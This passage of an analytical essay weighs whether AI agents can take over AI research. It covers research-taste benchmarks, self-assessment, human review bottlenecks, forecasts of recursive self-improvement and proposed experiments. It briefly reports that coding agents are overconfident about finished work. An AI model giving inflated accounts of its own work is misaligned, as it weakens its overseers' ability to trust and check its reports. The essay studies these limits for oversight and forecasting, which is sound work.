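Many research decisions have no such measure. Someone must decide whether a proposal is worth a month of work before anyone has done it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

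With 92 pairs, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best model may have been little better than a coin toss. The highest result among several models is also likely to be slightly inflated by luck. The apparent decline among newer models may therefore be noise, but there is no sign of the rapid improvement seen on tasks with a score.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) locates the weakness more precisely. It gave agents the published literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that the same research community published in 2026. The agents' taste fell well short of the community's. They were better at finding directions that researchers went on to pursue than at turning those directions into the concrete approaches researchers used. Because a proposal that matches no later paper could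 still be a good idea that everyone missed, experts also reviewed such proposals without knowing where they came from.

The models did better in Anthropic's test of judgement during a project. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session turned out then compared the answers with the person's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

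Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments where the person went wrong. At 127 other moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A model that overruled people at every step would discard many good decisions. It would be more useful if it could tell when its suggestion was likely to be better, which would require self-knowledge as well as judgement.

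### Judging research and knowing one's own limits

A test like TASTE measures how well a model picks the better of two proposals. A model can do this badly and still accurately judge when its picks are reliable, so a poor score does not show that models cannot recognize their own limits.

Suppose a model is right about 90% of the pairs in a group of 23 and about 50% of the other 69. Its overall score is

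$$\frac{0.9 \times 23 + 0.5 \times 69}{92} = 60\%,$$

the same as the best model's in TASTE. If it also gives 90% confidence on the 23 and 50% on the rest, it is a mediocre judge with excellent self-knowledge. It could decide the 23 pairs and pass the other 69 to people. If they were right 77% of the time on those, the combined score would be about 80%, better than people alone, and they would have a quarter less to read. Another model might be right 77% of the time and claim certainty every time. It would be the better judge of research, but nobody could tell which of its decisions to check.

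The two abilities can also be improved in different ways. More examples of good and bad proposals might improve a model's judgement, but to know how often that judgement is right, the model needs a record of its past decisions and their outcomes.

Research judgement and self-assessment overlap when an agent evaluates its own experiment. It has to judge both whether the result supports the conclusion and whether it may have made a mistake itself. Coding agents' overconfidence about finished work is direct evidence about the second judgement, while TASTE and *IdeaTaste* provide no evidence about either. A test of both would have agents review their own experiments and other agents' experiments of similar quality. If they reviewed both equally badly, the problem would be their judgement in general.

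### What people still do, and why

According to Anthropic, people are still better at research judgement, such as picking important problems, deciding whether to believe a result and recognising when to abandon an approach. At least four explanations could account for why people still do this work.

Agents may be unable to judge their own results. The frequent interventions at OpenAI fit this explanation, since an agent that recognised its mistakes would need less correction. But people also intervene when they change their minds or have information the agent lacks, and OpenAI's figures do not separate these cases. Anthropic's staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year, which could mean that Claude notices more of its mistakes or that it makes fewer.

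A second possibility is that agents are poor at choosing problems. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this is weak evidence because a plan takes far fewer words than the program that carries it out. A better measure is Anthropic's analysis of how people in general use its coding agent, which found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

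People may keep those decisions because agents make them badly or because people want to stay in charge. OpenAI says its staff decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and it would have reason to keep that arrangement even if a model made those decisions well. Human direction may add little when results can be scored. In another part of their experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already chosen the problems and benchmarks for both sets.

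Computing power limits research however good the agents are. In Cotra's model, ten times as much labour only doubles overall progress, because experiments still need chips. An episode at OpenAI also suggests that chips are scarce. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing time that researchers gave to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed time, so the researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

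Better self-assessment would help if it let agents predict which experiments were likely to fail and skip them. An agent that needs about 150 attempts to find a good training method could then save a lot of computing time. But predicting whether an idea will work is hard, as the human researchers' untested proposals show.

The last explanation is that people cannot review work as fast as agents produce it. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. The company now uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

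Self-assessment could save the most human time in review. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in a week, of which 100 are faulty, and people can review 300. If people choose changes at random, they will find about 30 of the faulty ones. If they review the 300 changes the agents are least sure of, and 70 of the faulty ones are among them, they will find 70 in the same time. Kaddour and colleagues' judges ranked finished patches little better than chance, so sorting by their estimates would have helped little. Newer models may do better, but this gain does not strictly require self-knowledge, because a separate reviewer could also sort the changes.

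These explanations are not exclusive, and removing one limit makes the others more important. This is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people's share of a project is $h$ and agents do the rest $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}.$$

If people do 20% of the work and agents do the other 80% ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than 5 times faster. A larger speedup requires reducing the human share, which includes checking the agents' work.

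### Whether full automation is close

People who expect full automation soon point to the accelerating pace of AI research. Cotra argues that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so informed forecasts have recently been too low.

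Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

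Anthropic also makes an argument that does not depend on models acquiring good judgement. It says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this kind of work well. If people do only the small part that sets direction, each can steer far more work than before. Models may also eventually acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

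That argument is a strong case for faster research but a weaker one for research without people. "Seeing what breaks" is easy when a training job crashes and hard when a model passes its tests for the wrong reason. Liu and van der Schaar's view that agents must learn to evaluate their own learning applies to the hard cases, where nobody has yet written a test. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar division among observers. Some see the start of a self-improvement loop in current AI-assisted research, while others see only people using tools in work they still direct.

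A shortage of good tests may become a problem for both sides. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Bot Mutiny notes that the benchmarks behind METR's estimate are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for further gains to show. Laboratories have so far been able to replace self-assessment with outside measurement. If the available tests become too easy, someone will have to build new ones, and a model that could identify where it was likely to fail would help decide what they should test.

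### Testing whether better self-assessment speeds research

The most direct test would give the same agents the same research tasks with and without better confidence estimates. One group of researchers would see each agent's estimates, corrected using its past results. A second would see no estimates, and a third would see the corrected estimates shuffled between tasks. If the first group produced a larger amount of sound work than the third with the same computing power and hours of review, the gain would have to come from the estimates being higher for good work than for bad. Comparing the first group with a fourth, which would see estimates from a different model, would show whether the agent's self-knowledge added anything to what another model could provide.

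A cheaper version of the experiment could use Chen, Wen and Kirchner's set-up, which already has a reliable score. Each agent could predict how well a method would do before training the small model, and skip the methods it expected to fail. Self-assessment would have sped up the research if these agents found equally good methods faster than both the original agents and agents that skipped the same number of methods at random.

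For research without a score, "shadow evaluations" could provide results to compare with agents' self-assessments. In these, researchers with unpublished papers grade agents' attempts at the questions those papers address. An agent cannot have read the answers in training, and the grader knows the problem well. If agents also graded their own attempts before seeing the researchers' grades, comparing the two sets of grades could show how well the agents knew which attempts had succeeded.

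Any gain would also have to speed up research as a whole. Suppose a project takes a person 10 hours to choose a question, 50 to write and run the code, 20 to wait for chips and 20 to check the results. Agents that cut the 50 hours to 5 would reduce the total from 100 hours to 55, making the project 1.8 times as fast. Halving the checking time as well would cut the total to 45 hours, making it 2.2 times as fast as it was originally. But if people already check results while other experiments wait for chips, halving that work would save their time without producing the next model any sooner.
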